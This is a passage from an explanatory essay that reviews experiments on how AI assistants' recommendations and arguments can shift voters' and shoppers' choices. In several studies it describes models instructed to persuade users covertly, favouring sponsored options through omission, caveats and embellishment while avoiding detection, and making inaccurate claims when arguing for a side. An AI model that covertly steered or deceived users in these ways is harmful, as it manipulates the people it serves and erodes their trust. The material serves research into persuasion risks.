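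Candidates listed first on a ballot may gain votes by attracting more campaign money, as well as from inattentive voters. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz (2020) studied a lottery for ballot positions in Colombia and found that campaigns placed at the top raised and spent more money and won more votes and seats. Parties and donors could respond to an AI assistant's rankings in the same way, by funding the candidates it recommends and giving up on the rest.

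### Search rankings and undecided voters

Search engines affect what voters read about candidates, whereas a ballot only lists their names. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*. Most of the experiments asked Americans about Australia's 2010 election, which the researchers assumed they would know little about. Participants read short descriptions of the two candidates for prime minister, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said which they preferred. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, but one group saw the pages favourable to Gillard first, another saw those favourable to Abbott first, and a third saw a mixture.

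Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that many participants did not notice the bias. These percentages describe the growth in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate, so they are larger than the change in percentage points. In one experiment the shift was 37.1%, which would raise a candidate's support from 50 people in 100 to about 69, or 19 percentage points.

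That is still a very large effect, but the conditions were close to ideal for producing one. The participants had no stake in the election, almost no prior knowledge, and only one source of information, and they gave their answers immediately after searching. The fifth experiment was more realistic because it involved 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election. The rankings influenced these voters too, but less, as one would expect of people who already knew the candidates and heard about them every day.

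Epstein, Robertson and two other researchers repeated the Australian experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017) and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results, so that the candidates took turns near the top, removed the effect. The replication shows that the original result was not due to chance, although two of the same researchers ran it with much the same design.

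An independent test, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), had a different outcome. Tim Draws and colleagues showed people with mild opinions search results on five debated topics. The results were balanced overall but ordered to favour one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whichever side the order favoured. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view presented in most of the pages they had opened. If so, ranking influences people mainly by determining what they read, and it has little effect when they read pages from both sides anyway.

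This explanation matters for AI assistants because their users often read a summary instead of the pages behind it. What an assistant selects would then be a greater concern than the order in which it presents it.

Epstein has argued that Google could decide close elections. Amit Singhal, then the company's head of search, replied in *Politico* that Google had never re-ranked results to manipulate its users. The experiments cannot settle that disagreement because they measure what a biased ranking could do under favourable conditions, not whether any company has used one.

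### What carries over to AI recommendations

The finding that transfers best to AI assistants is that presentation, like campaign messages, most strongly influences people who lack a firm preference or another cue, such as a party label. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research on nudges in general, which found that they work better when people already wanted the option and that disclosing the nudge made no difference. Since undecided voters have the most reason to ask an assistant for advice, the formula for ballot order implies a larger effect among the assistant's users than in the whole electorate.

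The sizes of the effects do not transfer so easily to AI recommendations. The 27-point average for defaults comes from people who got an option by doing nothing, whereas a voter has to act on a recommendation. The first name on a ballot comes with no claim that the candidate is better, and many voters know the order is arbitrary. An assistant that calls a candidate the best match gives the voter a reason to choose her, so its recommendation could have more influence than first place on a list. The voter can also ask the assistant follow-up questions, and the answers may expose a weak recommendation or make it more convincing.

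Order alone may matter less in a conversation than on a ballot or a results page. In a chat interface, placement alone changed few shoppers' choices. Only experiments with assistants can measure how much a recommendation adds to the effect of placement.

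## Experiments in which an AI recommends or advises

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate putting an option first from arguing for it, since a real assistant can do both at once. Early in 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book to receive, some with a search engine and some with an AI assistant. The researchers had picked a fifth of the titles at random to promote, and they warned only one group of participants about the promotion.

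### Placing a book first and arguing for it

The catalogue contained 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. People who used the search engine saw ten results per page, with two sponsored books at the top. The others told an AI assistant what they wanted to read. The assistant ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of its searches returned five matching books, one of them sponsored.

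| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top of each results page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | First in the row, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The model tried to talk people into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning | The same, with a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
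| Chat, hidden persuasion | The model tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who reported no bias.

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The result for search placement could be due to chance, and so could the further 4.4-point rise when sponsored books were placed first in a chat. Order alone therefore had little effect, at least when people could swipe through all five books and read a fair description of each.

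Persuasion made a much larger difference. With placement alone, 73.2% of the assistant's users chose a book that nobody was promoting. Persuasion lowered that share by 34.4 percentage points. If it put no one off a sponsored book, it won over about 47% of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. Hidden persuasion won over about 19% of them, so a provider that wanted to avoid exposure would give up more than half of the effect but still keep a large one. Only 14.6% of people in the hidden condition reported noticing any bias. Even when the model made no effort to hide its bias, only 22.3% reported noticing it, although Simon and Altay expect the public to notice all but the subtlest attempts at tilting.

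The models promoted the sponsored books partly by describing the others less favourably. They praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, so praise could not explain why only some people chose them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the other books, described them flatly, or linked the sponsored book to the person's own tastes. These are correlations, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, but they fit the earlier point that an answer can favour one option through omission and framing. Readers may discount effusive praise of one book but trust a warning that another starts slowly, because it sounds candid.

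Outright false claims were rare, but the models often embellished their descriptions, so the 61.2% does not measure truthful advice alone. In an earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two hypothetical products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 that had been told not to lie. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them toward the other product. Because this figure compares steering in opposite directions, the shift from neutral advice would be about 18 points if both directions worked equally well. About 61% of participants noticed the steering, perhaps because bias is easier to see with only two products, but it also influenced their choices.

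### Whether people stood by their choices

Participants in the book experiment could keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction, since people should readily give up a book they never wanted.

Indifference could also explain the results. In every condition, about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost more than seven times as much on average, so most probably cared little which book they got. Someone nearly indifferent between five novels is easy to sway and has little to regret afterwards.

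The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 1 percentage point among people who had used the search engine, which could be chance, and by 3 points after placement in a chat. It fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of the people who had first kept their book. Even people who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds at this rate, so they evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

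### Why warnings and labels did so little

The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment does not rule out a useful effect, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 12 points and the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half of the people who knew that the assistant would promote certain books chose one of them.

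Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the label on a book without recognising the assistant's arguments as a sales pitch. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. More than half of the users did not notice the disclosure, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references.

Warnings about the assistant itself have had similar results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people that tested three labels on a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users and agrees with them. A label saying only that the assistant was an AI did not change how people saw it. Labels that warned of its sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce its influence.

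Users may get fewer sponsored recommendations by changing what they ask for. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated tests in which models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user prompt first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-source models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. The tests had no human participants, and the models' instructions only hinted at the sponsorship. A provider could give firmer instructions, and a table can still leave options out.

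### Asking for advice on public money

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans each play a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants submitted a first plan to a chatbot, discussed its feedback with it and then made a final plan. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, had secret instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral.

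Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot gave 5.0 points more to education and 3.4 more to welfare, and took 6.6 from public safety. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. The three versions used mostly the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different themes, for example safety and obligations to veterans in the conservative version and fairness to vulnerable residents in the liberal one.

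About 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and it swayed them about as much as it swayed those who did not. This is weak evidence on its own, because the groups were small and researchers cannot randomly assign people to notice bias. But it matches what Werner and colleagues found with shoppers.

In a second task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They mostly used it like a search engine, usually asking first what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for its opinion. Its bias often influenced them anyway, even against their own party's usual position. On subjects that liberals tend to support, however, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no additional effect. A provider may therefore influence users without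 instructing its assistant to favor a side.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how often that happens. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without that instruction. The uninstructed conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful.

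*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that AI models shifted voters' preferences without being instructed to persuade. The researchers recruited 935 registered voters while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, and most of them discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. After five exchanges, Biden's lead had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%. Of the people who had been neutral, 24% moved towards Biden, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters supported him less strongly. The researchers could not tell which feature of the conversations caused the shift.

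The two results are compatible if models lean more when discussing candidates than single issues, or if newer models lean less. In either case, deliberate steering seems more powerful than an unintended lean.

### A verdict without an argument

The AI systems in these experiments gave reasons or descriptions along with their advice. A score without any explanation can also change people's choices, as Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*. They gave 773 American voters a quiz that supposedly compared their views with those of Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2019 election. Participants knew almost nothing about either man beyond a short, bland paragraph. The researchers ignored the quiz answers. They told one group that they agreed 85% with Morrison and 25% with Shorten, told another the reverse,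 and gave a control group 42% for each.

The number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 75.5%. If 50 people in 100 had supported him before the quiz, about 88 would have supported him afterwards. Participants' overall impression of him changed much less, from 7.2 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale. They seem to have trusted the score without coming to like him much more.

The score was made up, so this experiment tests deception rather than the selective use of true statements. It also measured voting intentions immediately afterwards, and participants could not check the score. None of them reported any bias, but the researchers had asked only whether anything "bothered" them. The size of the effect may reflect the candidates' unfamiliarity more than the influence of quizzes. Even so, the false score closely resembles an assistant's claim that a party is "best for you",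 because in both cases the voter sees a result but not the calculation behind it.

### Influence while writing

An AI can also shift opinions without recommending anything or answering questions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side.

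People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant with the opposite view had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. Laziness explains only part of the effect, since people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% of writers noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant shared their opinion, while 30% did when it disagreed.

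The control group did not use a neutral assistant, but the two biased assistants pushed opinions in opposite directions, so having help cannot alone explain the result. A later study by some of the same researchers used biased autocomplete suggestions in a survey on disputed subjects such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, even people who did not use the suggested text moved towards its position. Warnings before and after the task did not reduce this shift.

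People also leave most of what an AI writes for them unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were minor. Some participants may have been satisfied with the text. But the model's draft works much like a default, and a slight misstatement of someone's view is likely to remain.

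### How much evidence people require

An AI's recommendations can affect people's judgement without making their answers less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. One group worked alone. Three groups saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

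Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell yes from no from how readily they say yes:

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person finds, and F is the share of absent themes they wrongly report. Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

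Suppose a cautious person finds 50% of the real themes and wrongly reports 16% of the absent ones. Her sensitivity is 0 − (−1) = 1 and her threshold is 0.5. A less cautious person finds 84% and wrongly reports 50%. Her sensitivity is also 1, but her threshold is −0.5. Over 100 puzzles with a theme and 100 without, the cautious person misses 50 themes and imagines 16, while the other misses 16 and imagines 50. Each makes 66 mistakes, so counting only correct answers would not distinguish them.

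In the experiment, people without help were cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16. The recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, the recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21, and the recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The largest fall thus came with an explanation, although explanations are a common remedy for blind trust in AI. The tools without a recommendation made no reliable difference. Accuracy was similar in all five groups, and people who knew more about such puzzles lowered their thresholds as much as anyone else.

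These shifts are modest, and the puzzles had correct answers, unlike a choice between parties. But they matter because supporters of AI advice often judge it by how well it matches voters with parties. That measure will not show whether advice also makes people accept a match on weaker evidence. The tools without a recommendation resemble the assistant Koralus wants, which raises questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. People using them kept their standards but took longer, about 49 seconds per puzzle compared with 29 for the plain recommendation.

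### From books to ballots

Voters may be no more resistant than shoppers to a biased recommendation, even though an election matters more than a novel. Rational ignorance implies that a selfish person has more reason to choose her next book carefully than her next government. She will also know after fifty pages whether the book was a good choice, whereas a voter rarely finds out how another party would have governed. Bad advice about parties, unlike bad advice about books, therefore mostly cannot teach people to distrust the adviser.

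Prior opinions offer better protection. Epstein, Newland and Tang's *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) used the Epstein group's mock search engine again, this time with undecided voters and two candidates the voters knew well, Trump and Hillary Clinton. One biased search increased the number of people supporting the favoured candidate by 14.3%, compared with 39.0% in the group's 2017 experiment with unfamiliar Australian candidates. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but a smaller effect for familiar candidates is what one would expect. Most of the book buyers had probably never heard of many of the titles on offer, so they would have had no prior opinion of them.

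Party labels help for a similar reason. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party, but Fisher and colleagues found that people did move against their party's usual position, even when dividing money between familiar areas such as education and welfare. Party loyalty alone therefore offers limited protection, but a label on the ballot reminds partisan voters of their loyalties as they choose. Contests without party labels are the most similar to the bookshop because voters don't get that reminder.

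The sponsored books were also easy to recommend, because each search returned five titles that fitted the request and the researchers sponsored one at random. A model could promote it without contradicting anything the reader had said. Parties usually differ more. An assistant that recommended a free-market party to a committed socialist would have to ignore her stated views, and she would probably notice. It could more easily favor one of two close options, such as Parties A and B in the worked example, which agreed with the voter 90% and 87%. This would seldom move a voter from left to right, but it could decide a primary or determine which of two allied parties leads a government. However, random sponsorship makes the experiment's estimate too low in one respect, because a real advertiser could promote each product to the people most likely to want it, as Salvi and colleagues point out.

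The shoppers also had only one session with the assistant, while a voter might consult one for months. In Epstein, Newland and Tang's experiment, the increase in support grew from 14.3% after one search to 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested a simulated voice assistant that gave biased answers about candidates. One answer increased support for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, and six increased it by 65.8%. But the share of people who suspected bias also rose, from 4.9% to 40.7%, so repetition can make bias more noticeable as well as more persuasive. These repeated exposures took place in a single sitting, with no rival campaign responding to them. Kalla's field experiment, which lasted eight weeks, found almost no effect from covert arguments about policy.

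For these reasons, the percentages from the book experiment cannot be applied directly to votes. In that experiment, hidden persuasion raised sponsored choices by 13.8 percentage points compared with placement in a chat. The earlier example had 2 million undecided voters in an election with 10 million voters. If a tilted assistant had a tenth of that effect on the undecided voters, about 27,600 of them would switch, and the gap between the two parties would change by 0.55 percentage points. If it had a hundredth, the gap would change by less than 0.06 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

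## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary use

Political persuasion is the best way to find out how much of an experimental effect carries over to ordinary use, because researchers have now measured it in both settings. When they pay people to discuss politics with an AI that argues for one side, a few minutes of conversation often shift opinions by ten percentage points or more. But opinions hardly moved over eight weeks when an AI argued covertly with people who were using it for their own purposes.

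### When people are paid to talk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group.

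Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, in line with the weak results for microtargeting. Conversation had a larger effect, moving people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had reported no clear gain from conversation, but experiments with tens of thousands of participants can detect differences that smaller ones miss.

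A provider's training decisions can also make a model more persuasive, whether or not the provider intends it. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but trained differently by OpenAI differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, while the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Outsiders can also build persuasive systems without a provider's help. The researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most promising of a dozen possible replies.

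This persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. The models' claims were 81% accurate overall, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to result from making so many claims. One model, when told to invent facts, made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A provider that wanted to influence users might therefore lose little persuasive power by avoiding falsehoods, if it could find enough true claims to make.

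Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions on ballot measures. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted opinions by more than 10 points. Real campaigns also have more influence on ballot measures than on general elections.

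Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the models moved voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Although instructed to stick to facts, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. A provider could therefore give its model the same instructions for both sides and still leave one side's supporters with worse information.

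Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. An assistant that concealed its aim might meet less resistance, but it would have to argue less openly.

### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of a machine

The contest between AI and human experts, whose result Tadepalli accepts, shows how much of AI's advantage comes from speed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

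A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when its speed and length were limited. Under those limits, it lost its lead over coached debaters.

Participants were poor at telling which claims were true, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so people's protection from false claims depends more on which model they use than on how alert they are.

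Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. A campaign that persuaded voters in January would therefore have little remaining effect on them by November.

### From opinions to signatures

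People can shift their answers on a rating scale without changing what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

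The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

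In a further analysis that is more informative for elections, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. An assistant might similarly affect an election by encouraging one party's supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind about the parties. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and the researchers paid people to have the conversations that led to the signatures.

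### Which model, and at what price

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with videos and real political advertisements and found that these early chatbots were not consistently more persuasive.

Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. They also compared the leading models of late 2025, giving each either a plain instruction to persuade or one that told it to use facts:

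| Model | Average shift | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction to use facts seems to have made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, so filling a conversation with information doesn't work for every model. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by calling their state representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations with more of these appeals. This is only a correlation, since a model may make such appeals to people who are already changing their minds.

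The cost of persuading a voter depends on both the effect of a message and the cost of getting someone to receive it:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

Chen and colleagues estimated that showing someone a YouTube advertisement costs 5 cents. In their experiment, the human message had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. They assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive outside the experiment, which gives $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per voter persuaded. To find people willing to talk to a chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms for $3.68 per conversation. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full 5-point effect, which gives $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Paying people to take part lowered the figure to $53, or $48 on a survey website.

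The result depends on these assumptions. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, so the estimates do not show that the chatbot is the cheaper way to win votes.

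In one study, fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot (73 of 8,253) wrote at least two messages to it. The provider of an AI assistant doesn't need to recruit anyone, but people usually come to the assistant to talk about something other than politics.

### Eight weeks of unannounced arguments

Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski tested what a provider could achieve under those conditions. They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had an assistant could transfer their preferences. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, they paid everyone to have at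 least ten conversations a week.

- **Covert persuasion.** The chatbot argued against the user's own view on a universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.
- **Control.** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt persuasion.** The chatbot had no such instruction either, but in the final survey these participants had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

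The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it, since people have proposed it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
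| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the 1-point shift in support ran from a 1.6-point fall to a 3.7-point rise. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

Many participants in the covert group never received the treatment. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in that group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share rose to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

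### Why the covert arguments did so little

The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the people whose chatbot never mentioned basic income. To estimate the effect on those who did hear an argument, the researchers divided it by the increase in exposure that the instruction had caused:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The 51 points are lower than the 60% because they count only people whose chatbot argued for its assigned side, and because a few people in the other groups heard such arguments anyway. If 51 out of 100 people hear an argument because of the instruction, and the instruction has no effect on the other 49, then the 51 must account for all of the group's movement. That total is 100 × 0.034 = 3.4, or about 0.07 for each of the 51.

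That is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The most obvious explanation for the remaining factor of five is that the covert message was weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks before. If the overt effect faded as quickly as in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing a covert argument was 0.14. Neither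 comparison is exact, because the first uses a rate of fading measured on other issues and models, and the second is based on people who may differ from the rest. Both suggest that the gap would be much smaller than tenfold if the effects were measured after equal delays.

Repetition did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to make an argument. The third with the most predicted openings heard 1.87 arguments on average and the third with the fewest heard 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. The effects were so small, though, that the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in persuasion from repetition.

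A side experiment on the same platform comes closer to what a slanted adviser would do. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, with 0.101 remaining three weeks later. The effect was about five times the covert effect on basic income. Kalla and his co-authors treat the experiment as similar to overt persuasion because they had directed people to the topic. But the result also suggests that a slanted answer has much more influence when the user has come to discuss the subject than when the chatbot has to bring it up in a conversation about something else.

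### How users reacted

The covert arguments made people slightly warier of the chatbot. On five-point scales, the covert group rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. Their willingness to keep using it was 0.14 points lower, and their willingness to recommend it to a friend was 0.13 points lower. In standard deviations, the drop in willingness to keep using it was about three times as large as the shift in their opinions on basic income.

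Users rated the service lower even though no journalist had exposed it, which gives some support to the idea that competition restrains providers. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The payments may have kept some participants using a service they wanted to leave, so the experiment cannot show how many would have switched to a rival. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

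If a chatbot brings up basic income while someone is planning her budget, she has reason to wonder why. She may have less reason to be suspicious if it slants its answer to a question she asked, because she expected it to discuss the subject. The commercial cost of slanting answers could therefore be lower than the cost Kalla and his co-authors measured.

### How often people ask about elections

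Opportunities for such tilting depend on how often people bring up elections unprompted. Kalla and his co-authors cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last full week of September 2026. About 5.75% of them touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' platform, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

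Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found similar proportions in data from April and May. Politics accounted for about half a percent of American conversations, roughly the same as home furnishing, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Together, that is about 0.015% of all American conversations, close to Anthropic's figure for voting recommendations. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

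These are shares of conversations, and the share of people is much larger. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week, or 80 over eight weeks. One conversation about how to vote is then only 1.25% of a user's total. If 0.01% of all conversations are requests for a recommendation and nobody asks twice, about 0.8% of users will ask within the eight weeks. On the same assumptions, the 0.51% of conversations about elections could involve as many as 41% of users. The true share is surely lower, because people interested in politics ask repeatedly.

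The figure for recommendations is also uncertain, since 0.01% of 250,000 conversations is only about 25. Anthropic took its sample more than a month before election day, when many voters had not yet looked at their ballots. People can also get advice without asking for it. A voter who asks only what the candidates for county judge think about bail may choose one of them because of how the answer describes them.

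Kalla and his co-authors add that the people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. This seems likely for people who argue with a chatbot about the president, but it is less clear for people who look up an unfamiliar race, because even engaged voters may know nothing about the candidates for a local office.

### Looking for AI in the midterm results

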